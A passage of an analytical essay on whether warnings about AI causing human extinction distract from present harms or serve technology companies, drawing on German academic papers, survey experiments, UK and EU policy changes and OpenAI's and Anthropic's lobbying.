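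The second project is a series of round tables with the Mercator Foundation for people who decide about AI in companies. It started from the observation that many firms publish ethical guidelines but few apply them. The guidelines mostly name goals such as safety, fairness and the well-being of society, and the GI's staff wanted to find out what these words should mean in daily work. Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction argue that they could crowd out this kind of work, but in this case it continued.

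The GI's formal positions look quite different. On 24 August 2023, four weeks after the interior ministry sent out a draft law to protect critical facilities, the GI issued a seven-page response, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der CER-Richtlinie* (2023). That year it also commented on the health ministry's digital strategy. It welcomed most of the goals, but criticised the plan to store patients' data centrally and called an analysis of the security risks "absolutely imperative". In both cases the GI was responding to a government plan and had expertise on the details.

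The extinction warnings gave it no such occasion, because no ministry had sent out a bill on superintelligence and the May statement made no detailed proposal for a committee to comment on. This may explain the lack of a resolution better than agreement or disagreement with the critics.

The society's membership probably matters too. In 2019 it had about 20,000 individual and 250 corporate members, and Regitz has worked for the German software company SAP since 1994. In 2022 it honoured Stefan Wrobel, among others, and praised him for bringing machine learning into industry. One of its 2023 junior fellows is an IBM researcher who wants to work on the ethical design of algorithms and on energy-saving data centres. The GI also made Weizenbaum an honorary member, but it honours people for very different achievements, and an honour does not commit it to the recipient's opinions.

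Members and staff at the society's 2023 workshops on its purpose often called it the "voice of informatics" and described its work with words such as "scientifically sound", "neutral" and "open". A contested thesis about the motives of Altman or Hinton would be hard to reconcile with "neutral". Still, the GI sometimes takes sides. The same annual report includes a piece titled "Clear words: chat control", about the plan to have online services search private messages for images of child abuse.

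An individual signature is easier to get than a resolution. The BvD, the data protection officers' association, needed only its chairman's signature and a press release to appear to support the pause letter. A GI resolution would have needed a majority in a body that includes critics, AI researchers and people from industry.

### The same warning from outside the tradition

One of the sharpest German formulations of the distraction claim appears in *Generative KI*, a discussion paper finalised in September 2024 for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024), a philosopher, a lawyer and a computer scientist who do not write for the FIfF or the Weizenbaum Institute, call for attention to the real and urgent dangers of AI systems that produce text and images. They say people must first avoid being distracted by *Scheindebatten*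 (sham debates) about the singularity, the end of humanity through AI, the dissolution of the labour market, legal personhood for machines and the supposed consciousness of chatbots.

According to its first pages, the paper's theses and recommendations are not a position of the national academy, and its three authors do not necessarily agree on every point. The academy uses this format to let scientists start discussions, but journalists could easily report the paper as the academy's verdict.

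The list of sham debates is also broader than critics in the FIfF would accept. Rehak and Hügel count changes in the labour market among the actual dangers. The two views are compatible if "dissolution" means the end of all paid work, but a reader who remembers only that talk of lost jobs is a distraction would learn the opposite of what the critics in the FIfF intended.

Simon and colleagues support the distraction claim mainly by saying that AI systems so far have no understanding or consciousness and only recombine patterns. This is a fair objection to claims that chatbots are conscious but, like Rehak's argument, it doesn't apply to warnings about losing control of AI. Neither they nor Rehak offer evidence that the extinction debate has taken anything away from other subjects.

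Their discussion of present problems is much stronger. They start with bias, noting that a system trained on data from 1950 would still decide by the standards of 1950 in 2024. Then they criticize a popular remedy for opaque systems, software that explains an AI's decision afterwards. Suppose a bank's system refuses Mr Schmidt a loan, and a second program gives his age and low income as the reasons. A complex neural network has no single true reason for its decision, so the second program looks for a plausible one, and different methods often produce different reasons. A bank could even combine a discriminating system with an explainer that always gives unobjectionable grounds, and no outside test, however thorough, could reveal this. Asking a chatbot to explain itself doesn't help either, because the explanation is just more text that sounds likely.

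They conclude that people should use simpler models that a human can read, such as decision trees, wherever a decision has to be justified, even if the results are sometimes worse. They doubt that human supervision would help much in court, because checking the AI's summary of a huge case file against the original would use up the time saved. These arguments concern loans and trials, but if outsiders cannot find out why a system did something, they will also find it hard to be sure that a much more capable one is doing what its makers intended, which worries many signatories of the 2023 warnings.

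Mattern and Wagner (2026) reach a similar view from a more technical starting point in *Wie radikal sind die Wirkungen der neuen KI*. The paper is based on a talk that Dorothea Wagner, a computer scientist in Karlsruhe, gave at the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences in October 2025, and she wrote it with Friedemann Mattern of ETH Zurich. They explain that a language model continues a text one word at a time. After the German words for "Paris is a", it might give "city" a probability of 17 per cent and "Mass" 10 per cent, presumably because of the saying that Paris is worth a Mass. A setting called temperature determines how often the program picks a less likely word. The model stores everything it has learned in a huge table of numbers, which normally doesn't change while people use it.

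From this they conclude that a language model has no consciousness or motivation of its own, so it does not strive to conquer the world or recruit people for sinister plans, and one can safely feed it dystopian novels. This is the most confident version of the tool claim. On the next page, however, they write that a model straight out of its first training may produce poison recipes or murder plans when asked, which is why companies train it further to behave. So the texts a model learns from do affect what a malicious user can do with it. The lack of motivation also applies to the bare model, whereas companies now build such models into agents that pursue goals someone gives them.

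Mattern and Wagner write that a neural network builds an implicit model of the field its data come from, whereas Rehak denies that these systems have any internal representation. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed the best conventional chess program within hours. Language models can add numbers that never appeared together in their training texts, but they make more mistakes as the numbers get longer, so they have evidently learned something other than the method children learn at school. Mattern and Wagner wonder whether this shows some degree of emergence, the appearance of abilities nobody built in.

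They also share the critics' dislike of hype, and call the talk of "superhuman" AI and a singularity somewhat irritating. They blame this talk partly on the vagueness of the word "intelligence" and, like Rehak, cite chess as an example. They attribute the enormous investments to the fear of missing a global business, without citing extinction warnings as a cause, and expect a landing in reality that may be soft or rather hard.

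Mattern and Wagner cite Weizenbaum's book on opaque programs with respect, but they draw a more relaxed conclusion than he did. They write that we trust a guide dog although it cannot give reasons and sometimes makes a fatal mistake. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without knowing exactly how it works. They can imagine a society that accepts a few inexplicable accidents from tested self-driving cars in return for a large benefit, if someone settles who is liable. Weizenbaum thought computers should not be given certain tasks, however well they performed them.

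### How far the critique is an institutional position

The Weizenbaum Institute has published part of the critique under its own name. Its brochure treats superintelligence as science fiction, places today's predictions in a long line of failed ones and devotes most of its pages to present harms. It does not include the accusation of skilful distraction that Rehak and Hügel make in the FIfF letter. The GI has adopted neither the critique nor the warnings. Its ten questions show only that people chosen by a GI project cared about many of the same problems four years before the dispute began.

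The Leopoldina paper and the Heidelberg talk make it harder to treat the criticism as peculiar to a left-wing or pacifist milieu. The judgment that extinction is a sham debate, or that language models cannot want anything, is evidently respectable among German professors who have no connection with the FIfF's campaigns. This gives the judgment more weight as a professional opinion, although several people can make the same weak inference that a system without consciousness is not dangerous. The explanation of why the warnings exist and whom they serve is more specific to the critics. The brochure does not offer that explanation, so anyone who quotes the explanation should attribute it to the author who gives it.

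## Do extinction warnings take attention away from present harms?

In their letter of December 2023, Rehak and Hügel accused prominent signatories of the May statement of distracting people from the current dangers of AI. The Leopoldina paper made a similar complaint the following year. Neither publication measured attention, perhaps because the point seems obvious. The distraction claim is causal, and it holds only if three things are true. First, attention has to be scarce, so that more of it for one subject leaves less for others, as when a minister who spends the morning on superintelligence cannot spend it on data workers in Kenya. Second, extinction warnings have to draw attention from present harms in particular, and not from gadget reviews or stock market news. Third, the loss of attention has to change somebody's decision, for instance about a law or a research budget.

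### Shares and numbers

Suppose a country's newspapers print 100 articles about AI in one year, 60 of them on present harms. The next year, extinction warnings make headlines and the papers print 300 articles about AI, 120 of them on present harms. Two people could read these invented figures in opposite ways, because the share of articles on present harms has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent while their number has doubled.

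Whether the number or the share of articles about present harms matters more depends on how much a person reads. Someone who reads everything about AI now reads twice as much about present harms. But a person who has time for only ten articles, picked at random, now gets four about present harms on average, down from six. Members of parliament probably have time for only a few articles, so a falling share could matter to them even while the number rises.

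Neither figure shows the effect of the warnings, because ChatGPT was drawing journalists to the subject at the same time. That effect depends on how much coverage would have grown without them. If the share of articles on present harms had stayed at 60 per cent and coverage had grown to 200 articles anyway, readers would have got the same 120 articles on present harms, so the warnings made no difference to that number. If coverage had grown to 300, they would have got 180, so the warnings reduced the number by 60. If it had stayed at 100, they would have got 60, so the warnings increased the number by 60. Nobody can observe the year without warnings, so researchers have to approximate it.

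### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They used Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

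One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

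Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a hypothesis after seeing the data. With so many tests, some will seem to succeed by chance, so they also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

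The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
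|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would their impact be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How great would their impact be? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

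Six of the seven estimates are positive, meaning that people who had read about extinction also thought slightly worse of AI's immediate effects. Only the first estimate is statistically solid. It also comes from the vaguest question, which people may have answered with both the likelihood of a harm and the size of its impact in mind. From the second study on, the researchers asked about the two separately.

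A critic can cite the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was meant partly to check whether the earlier results would hold. It had more participants and found no such drop, although its design differed slightly because each person rated every statement instead of one per category. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. That conclusion is fair, and more cautious than their article's title, because the results leave room for a small effect in either direction.

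In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of both kinds about the same. This is odd if they took "existential" literally, since extinction would be worse than any case of biased software. Perhaps many people use a ten-point scale to say that something is bad, without comparing it with other harms.

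The experiment also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. The researchers chose what everyone read, but in a newspaper a headline about extinction may replace one about the Dutch child benefits scandal, which is the kind of loss that worries the critics. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose among them. Participants also read five headlines once, while the public has been reading about extinction for years. All of them lived in the United States or Britain, so the results are only indirect evidence about Germany.

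### A philosophical reconstruction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the reasoning behind the claim that extinction warnings take attention away from present harms. Most of the seven authors are philosophers. One, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral, though this does not make the analysis wrong. The paper takes the argument from the English-language press, including a 2023 *Nature* editorial and remarks by Timnit Gebru, and does not discuss the German critics.

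In their version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. A second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They ask whether each of these effects exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

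Their best objection concerns the first effect. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to 25.2 billion dollars, but they see no evidence that warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. As with the invented newspapers, two things that rise together may have a common cause.

On the second effect, they note that academics and civil society groups signed the May statement alongside the executives. Executives also dominated public debates about tobacco and energy, and usually played down the dangers. On the third, Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, so a present harm could hurt a company more than talk of the future helped it. OpenAI whistleblowers also accused the company of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling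 regulators about risks, which a company that wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to do.

Swoboda and colleagues treat the four effects together, but a critic's argument needs only one of them to hold. They concede that self-regulation campaigns, abstract talk about future systems and a one-sided legislative agenda could each distract to some degree. They also describe a real conflict, in which two legislators have to agree on one bill and one of them has to give way. A legislator who worries about discrimination may want companies to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while one who worries about extinction may think this would achieve nothing.

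The German critics also rely on a simpler idea than any of the four effects, that attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues reply that when one side gains attention or resources, the other does not always lose them. They support this mainly with a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations in the field still had funding. This is evidence against a collapse, but if funding for extinction research grew over the same period, steady funding for everything else would be a falling share of the total.

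They are less convincing on the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They grant that it emphasised existential risk, but say climate summits likewise deal with global warming before habitat loss because international meetings are for global problems. But the exploitation of data workers is international too. A company in California may pay people in Nairobi to filter the output of a chatbot that Germans use, and no single government can regulate the whole chain.

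Other writers question whether people must choose between the two kinds of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial, arguing that people can care about both and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does can make other dangers to humanity worse. For instance, fabricated videos that ruin trust in the news could also mislead a government during a nuclear crisis. Bläsius and Siekmann, who wrote about false alarms for the FIfF's journal, would probably see no conflict between concern about present harms and concern about extinction.

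These replies show that people can and perhaps should worry about both extinction and present harms. The critics can accept this and still argue that busy officials do not attend to both.

### From readers to officials

The critics' best reply to the experiments is that they measured the concerns of individuals rather than the priorities of institutions. A newspaper reader can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearing days, a ministry has only a few people who understand machine learning, and a foundation has a fixed sum to divide. Extinction warnings could therefore push present harms off these agendas even if they distracted no voters.

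*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

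In Germany, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who carried out the review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, make the institutional argument at greater length. All three were at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Bareis was also at the University of Fribourg. They write that politicians and the public have limited attention, and that resources spent on one possible future "inevitably" come at the expense of other futures or of present problems. "Inevitably" is too strong, because total resources can grow. The German research ministry funded the review, so extinction talk has attracted some public money even for its critics.

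The reply describes a plausible mechanism, but it needs examples in which officials paid less attention to present harms because of extinction warnings. Governments have at least two other reasons to change their AI priorities, national security and economic competitiveness, and both have grown stronger since 2023.

### Von der Leyen quotes the warning

Bareis and colleagues begin with such examples. The best known is the *2023 State of the Union Address*, which Ursula von der Leyen gave to the European Parliament that September as President of the European Commission. She said that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help with climate change, but that nobody should underestimate the very real threats. She then read out the May statement in full.

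Extinction was the only danger from AI that she described in that passage. Shortly before, she had mentioned disinformation and privacy, but as problems of the internet, and elsewhere she spoke of AI as one of several challenges for the labour market. She did not mention discrimination. The critics are right that extinction crowded out everything else, if the measure is who was quoted in a speech that millions could hear about.

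Ursula von der Leyen used an extinction warning to urge Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, though much of the Act deals with present harms from software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa. She had promised legislation on AI in her 2019 political guidelines, long before the warnings. She also proposed an international panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

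The warnings may have had more influence on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, because the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on them and lawmakers negotiated the final one in 2023. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for these models. But the chapter did not replace any of the rules about jobs and loans.

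The American example is California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for the largest models, made companies liable and created an oversight board. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same bill as evidence of the opposite, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said that it could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. He also signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, videos or recordings of people). SB 1047 took up some of the legislature's time, but it did not stop these other bills from becoming law.

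Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped make the extinction agenda central to American policymaking. Andreessen is a poor example, because he opposes extinction warnings. Their evidence on policy consists of examples in the introduction to their literature review. They did not count laws or compare budgets, and the 81 papers they reviewed were academic articles about AI, not government documents.

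### London replaces "safety" with "security"

The British case looks more like displacement. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in the months when, as *Big bang, low bar* notes, the extinction question had reached 10 Downing Street. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on the technology's most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

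Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He cited a report led by Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed in the institute's remit while discrimination did not, which clearly illustrates the critics' argument.

However, the institute also kept a good deal of work on present harms. The government named fraud, cyberattacks and images of child sexual abuse, and it created a new team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Fraud is also on Rehak's list. The government had separated crime from discrimination, and grouped future dangers with some present harms.

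Most of the reasons Kyle and his department gave concerned national security and growth. He said that the AI abilities that matter most for national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The institute was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the cyber security agency. The department also hoped that public confidence would persuade more businesses to use AI. On the same day, it announced an agreement with the American company Anthropic about AI in public services and the economy.

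Observers at the time did not blame extinction warnings either. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who feared a move from "safety" towards "national security". They thought the label "safety" had protected work on bias, although many people in the German debate associate it with fantasies about superintelligence.

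A House of Lords committee had called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It wanted policymakers to address more immediate security risks: cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The first two are also on the renamed institute's list, and bias is not among the four. Politicians who accept the distraction claim can therefore end up with priorities close to those that alarmed critics of the renaming.

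The article that reports the committee's view also objects that a focus on immediate harms, as wealthy countries usually understand it, does not capture what AI may do to the global South. If that is right, some present harms take attention away from others. British fraud victims may get more attention than people who label data in Kenya, even when nobody mentions extinction.

The warnings could also have contributed in a subtler way. People who talk about extinction rank dangers by how many people they could kill, and discrimination in hiring will always come near the bottom of that scale. If British officials learned this way of ranking from the extinction debate, it may have made it easier for them to describe bias as less than a serious risk. But they could have learned it elsewhere, since police forces and armies ranked threats by severity long before the pause letter.

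It is also hard to say how much work the institute gave up. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said that its work would not change. If they were right, the institute had little work on bias to give up. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but his letter contains no figures for their staff or funding, which one would need to judge whether work on bias had lost out.

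### Brussels postpones the rules for hiring software

A change to EU law in the summer of 2026 seems to fit the distraction claim even better. The AI Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start of both the strict duties for many "high-risk" systems and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties. The power to fine began on schedule, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

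High-risk systems are those that can seriously threaten people's health, safety or rights. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists workplace examples, such as software that screens CVs, ranks applicants, monitors employees or supports decisions to dismiss them. The category also covers systems used in credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. The duties for these uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

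Some people will lose more than sixteen months of protection because of the delay. If a system is on the market before the new date, the Act covers it only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards, although systems for public authorities have their own rule. A company that starts selling software in 2027 to sort job applications may therefore avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponed rules cover several of the uses that Rehak calls careless.

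So the rules on present harms were delayed while the makers of the most general models came under supervision. But in the recitals, the explanatory opening of the law, lawmakers gave reasons unrelated to extinction: technical standards were not ready and national authorities had started late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly explains that companies were to have standards and guidelines before they had to follow the rules, since the standards translate general legal requirements into concrete steps.

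Competitiveness was the larger motive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) recalls that discussion of the law centred on simplification, reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. She does not side with the critics, because she thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission has proposed ten such simplification packages since February 2025. Others concern agriculture, chemicals, defence and the car industry, and fear of superintelligence does not explain delays to rules on chemicals.

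Raposo links the law to the ideas of Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. In her September 2023 speech, a few minutes before she quoted the extinction statement, von der Leyen announced that she had asked Draghi for a report on Europe's competitiveness. The competitiveness part of the speech did more to postpone the rules for hiring software than the extinction part did.

The contrast between future and present is also less sharp than the dates suggest. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The last two duties matter to artists and writers who are already being harmed because companies have used their work without asking. Only the makers of the most powerful models also have to assess wider dangers. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine also began in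 August 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out that from 2 December 2026 the Omnibus itself bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which Bengio and other experts helped to write, was ready before the first duties for those models began in August 2025. The standards for high-risk systems were still not ready a year later. A critic could still see this as a sign that extinction warnings drew effort away from present harms. It would be good evidence for that claim if the Commission had moved scarce specialists from the standards to the code because of the warnings. But different bodies prepared the two, and hundreds of pages of standards for many industries take longer to agree on than one code for a few companies.

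Concern about competitiveness delayed the hiring rules in Brussels. It had also helped to defeat California's bill against catastrophic risks, which Newsom worried would burden local AI companies. The same concern therefore worked against both people who want to protect job applicants and people who fear extinction.

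## Do extinction warnings serve American technology companies?

A company saves money when lawmakers postpone a rule. It is less obvious how a company could gain by calling its own product a danger to humanity, since that would seem to scare off customers. Critics have described four ways. The warning might advertise the product, lead to rules that competitors can't afford, shift blame from the company to the machine, or justify a race between nations.

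### How a company could gain from a warning

The most popular explanation is that the warnings are advertising. According to taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, doomsday forecasts are mostly marketing, because they praise what AI can do even while they describe it as the end of the world. An investor who hears that a program might outwit humanity may conclude that it can also do ordinary office work. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to issue warnings when they need money or have something to launch and to stop once the warnings frighten buyers, whereas a sincerely worried manager would also warn when it was inconvenient.

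The taz article quotes Elon Musk's remark that with AI we are summoning the demon, which he made in 2014, when he had no AI company of his own. Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That was months before he and Musk founded OpenAI and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Both men were therefore warning about AI before they had a product, though the warnings may still have helped them. OpenAI started as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and the promise attracted researchers and donors.

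Danger can help sell a product when customers have a use for the dangerous ability. Christoph Marischka describes a case from the spring of 2026 in the magazine of IMI, a German research group that opposes militarisation. The American company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software that banks, power grids and governments use. Governments, large banks and technology firms reacted frantically, and forty companies and institutions in the United States and Britain got access. They wanted to find the holes in their own software before somebody else did. An extinction warning offers customers no such use, so it can advertise a product only indirectly, by suggesting that the product is powerful in general. Anthropic also kept most customers away from Mythos, which is an odd way to advertise unless the company wanted the model to seem exclusive.

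The second possible gain is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to bind them to their own advantage. Suppose a law requires a yearly audit that costs ten million euros. A company with revenue of ten billion euros would spend a thousandth of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of twenty million would spend half. A large company that wanted this advantage would ask for licences and audits for everybody, whereas one that feared catastrophe would support rules for the biggest models, including its own, even if small competitors were exempt.

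Extinction warnings could help companies shift blame without any new law. In the newspaper interview *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (Bergt, 2026), the Berlin AI researcher says the main problem is irresponsibility, and the newspaper's summary adds that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. A column listed in netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* makes a similar point about the myths that AI companies create around themselves and their products. A company with this motive would warn about AI while fighting every attempt to make it pay for damage. A company that sincerely feared extinction should accept liability, because the prospect of paying makes every developer more careful. But companies can also blame AI without warning of extinction, as the Canadian airline did when it blamed its chatbot for a false discount.

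The argument for an AI race is that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so the right people should build it first. Altman made this argument in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In a July 2024 article for the *Washington Post*, he described the rivals as authoritarian governments instead, and called for the United States to invest heavily in data centres and power plants.

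The philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff sees the same reasoning throughout the industry. In taz's *Anna-Verena Nosthoff über KI*, she says that these firms all assume the race to AGI is unstoppable, and that each believes only it can develop a "good" superintelligence. She finds it completely unclear how OpenAI or Anthropic would do so. If a company issues a warning mainly to justify the race, it should go on to ask for subsidies, electricity and fewer rules. If it mainly fears AI, it should seek an agreement that also slows its rivals. But people can sincerely believe in the race, as some physicists did when they built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one. Companies' conduct in the race is therefore weaker evidence about their sincerity than their conduct on liability or licences.

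### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

The critics' best evidence comes from the spring of 2023. On 16 May Altman told a committee of the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. Six days later he and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority like the one for nuclear energy. They wanted companies to be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits, and likened the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. That same week Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. The extinction statement was published on 30 May with his signature.

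Using documents obtained from the European Commission, *Time* magazine reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not put such systems in the high-risk category, but set separate requirements for them.

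OpenAI thus asked for strict rules for machines that did not exist and light ones for products it was selling. A company that wanted to look responsible with little burden on its business would be expected to do this. But it does not prove insincerity, because someone can consistently think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much more capable successor could be deadly. OpenAI also wrote the lobbying paper in September 2022, eight months before the extinction statement, so it was not trying to escape the consequences of its own warning.

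Regulatory capture explains these proposals poorly. The threshold would have exempted start-ups with small models from licensing, whereas a company that wanted to burden them would have proposed a very low threshold or none. However, OpenAI would have had a strong influence on where the threshold was set, because hardly anyone outside the leading laboratories could measure the relevant capabilities in 2023. Altman's threat to leave Europe is harder to reconcile with sincere concern, since he had just asked the US Congress to regulate his company and objected as soon as the European Parliament was about to do so.

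### Companies that rejected the rules

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a more direct test. It applied only to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, so it would have burdened mainly the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in August that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate such dangers. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had to obey it.

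Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied to Kwon that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote.

SB 1047 was a burdensome law and most of the big companies fought it, which counts against the idea that they warn of extinction to obtain such laws. A critic can reply that their opposition proves something worse, that they never meant the warnings. But if supporting regulation shows regulatory capture and opposing it shows hypocrisy, no conduct could ever count in a company's favour. The critic therefore has to decide beforehand which version of the interest claim to defend. SB 1047 supports the hypocrisy version against OpenAI, but only weakly against Anthropic, which accepted a law after bargaining for a softer one, and hardly at all against Musk.

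Some of the richest people in the industry also argue that extinction warnings serve technology companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whom Rainer Rehak's essays portray as a preacher of salvation through AI, compared the people giving these warnings to the two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol: Baptists, who sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers, who wanted to sell it illegally. In his view, some laboratory heads are the bootleggers, because regulation would protect them from start-ups. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

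Andreessen invests in AI start-ups and wants as few rules as possible, so the accusation suits him. That doesn't make it wrong, but German critics who want more regulation should notice that an opponent of regulation is using their argument. His position also shows that American technology companies have different interests in this dispute. A laboratory with one closed model, an investor with shares in a hundred start-ups and a chip manufacturer that sells to all of them would gain from quite different rules.

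European companies and governments also resisted rules for large models. In June 2023 more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault warned in an open letter that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In November Germany, France and Italy proposed in a joint paper that makers of foundation models, the large models that other products build on, should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were developing such models and had pressed for light rules. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral.

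The three governments argued that the law should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. This resembles the tool claim, and it was commercially useful. If a model is only a tool, the duty to prevent damage falls mostly on the bank or hospital that uses it, and less on the manufacturer. Rehak never asked for manufacturers to be exempt and would hold them responsible. But a company can profit from the tool claim as well as from an extinction warning, and in the autumn of 2023 two European companies were in a position to do so.

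### Warners who sell nothing

The claim that extinction warnings serve the companies' interests is hardest to defend when the people giving the warnings gain nothing from the companies' success. Yoshua Bengio had no laboratory to promote as a rival to OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment and won the Nobel prize in economics, joined Bengio in a similar appeal before the British safety summit of November 2023.

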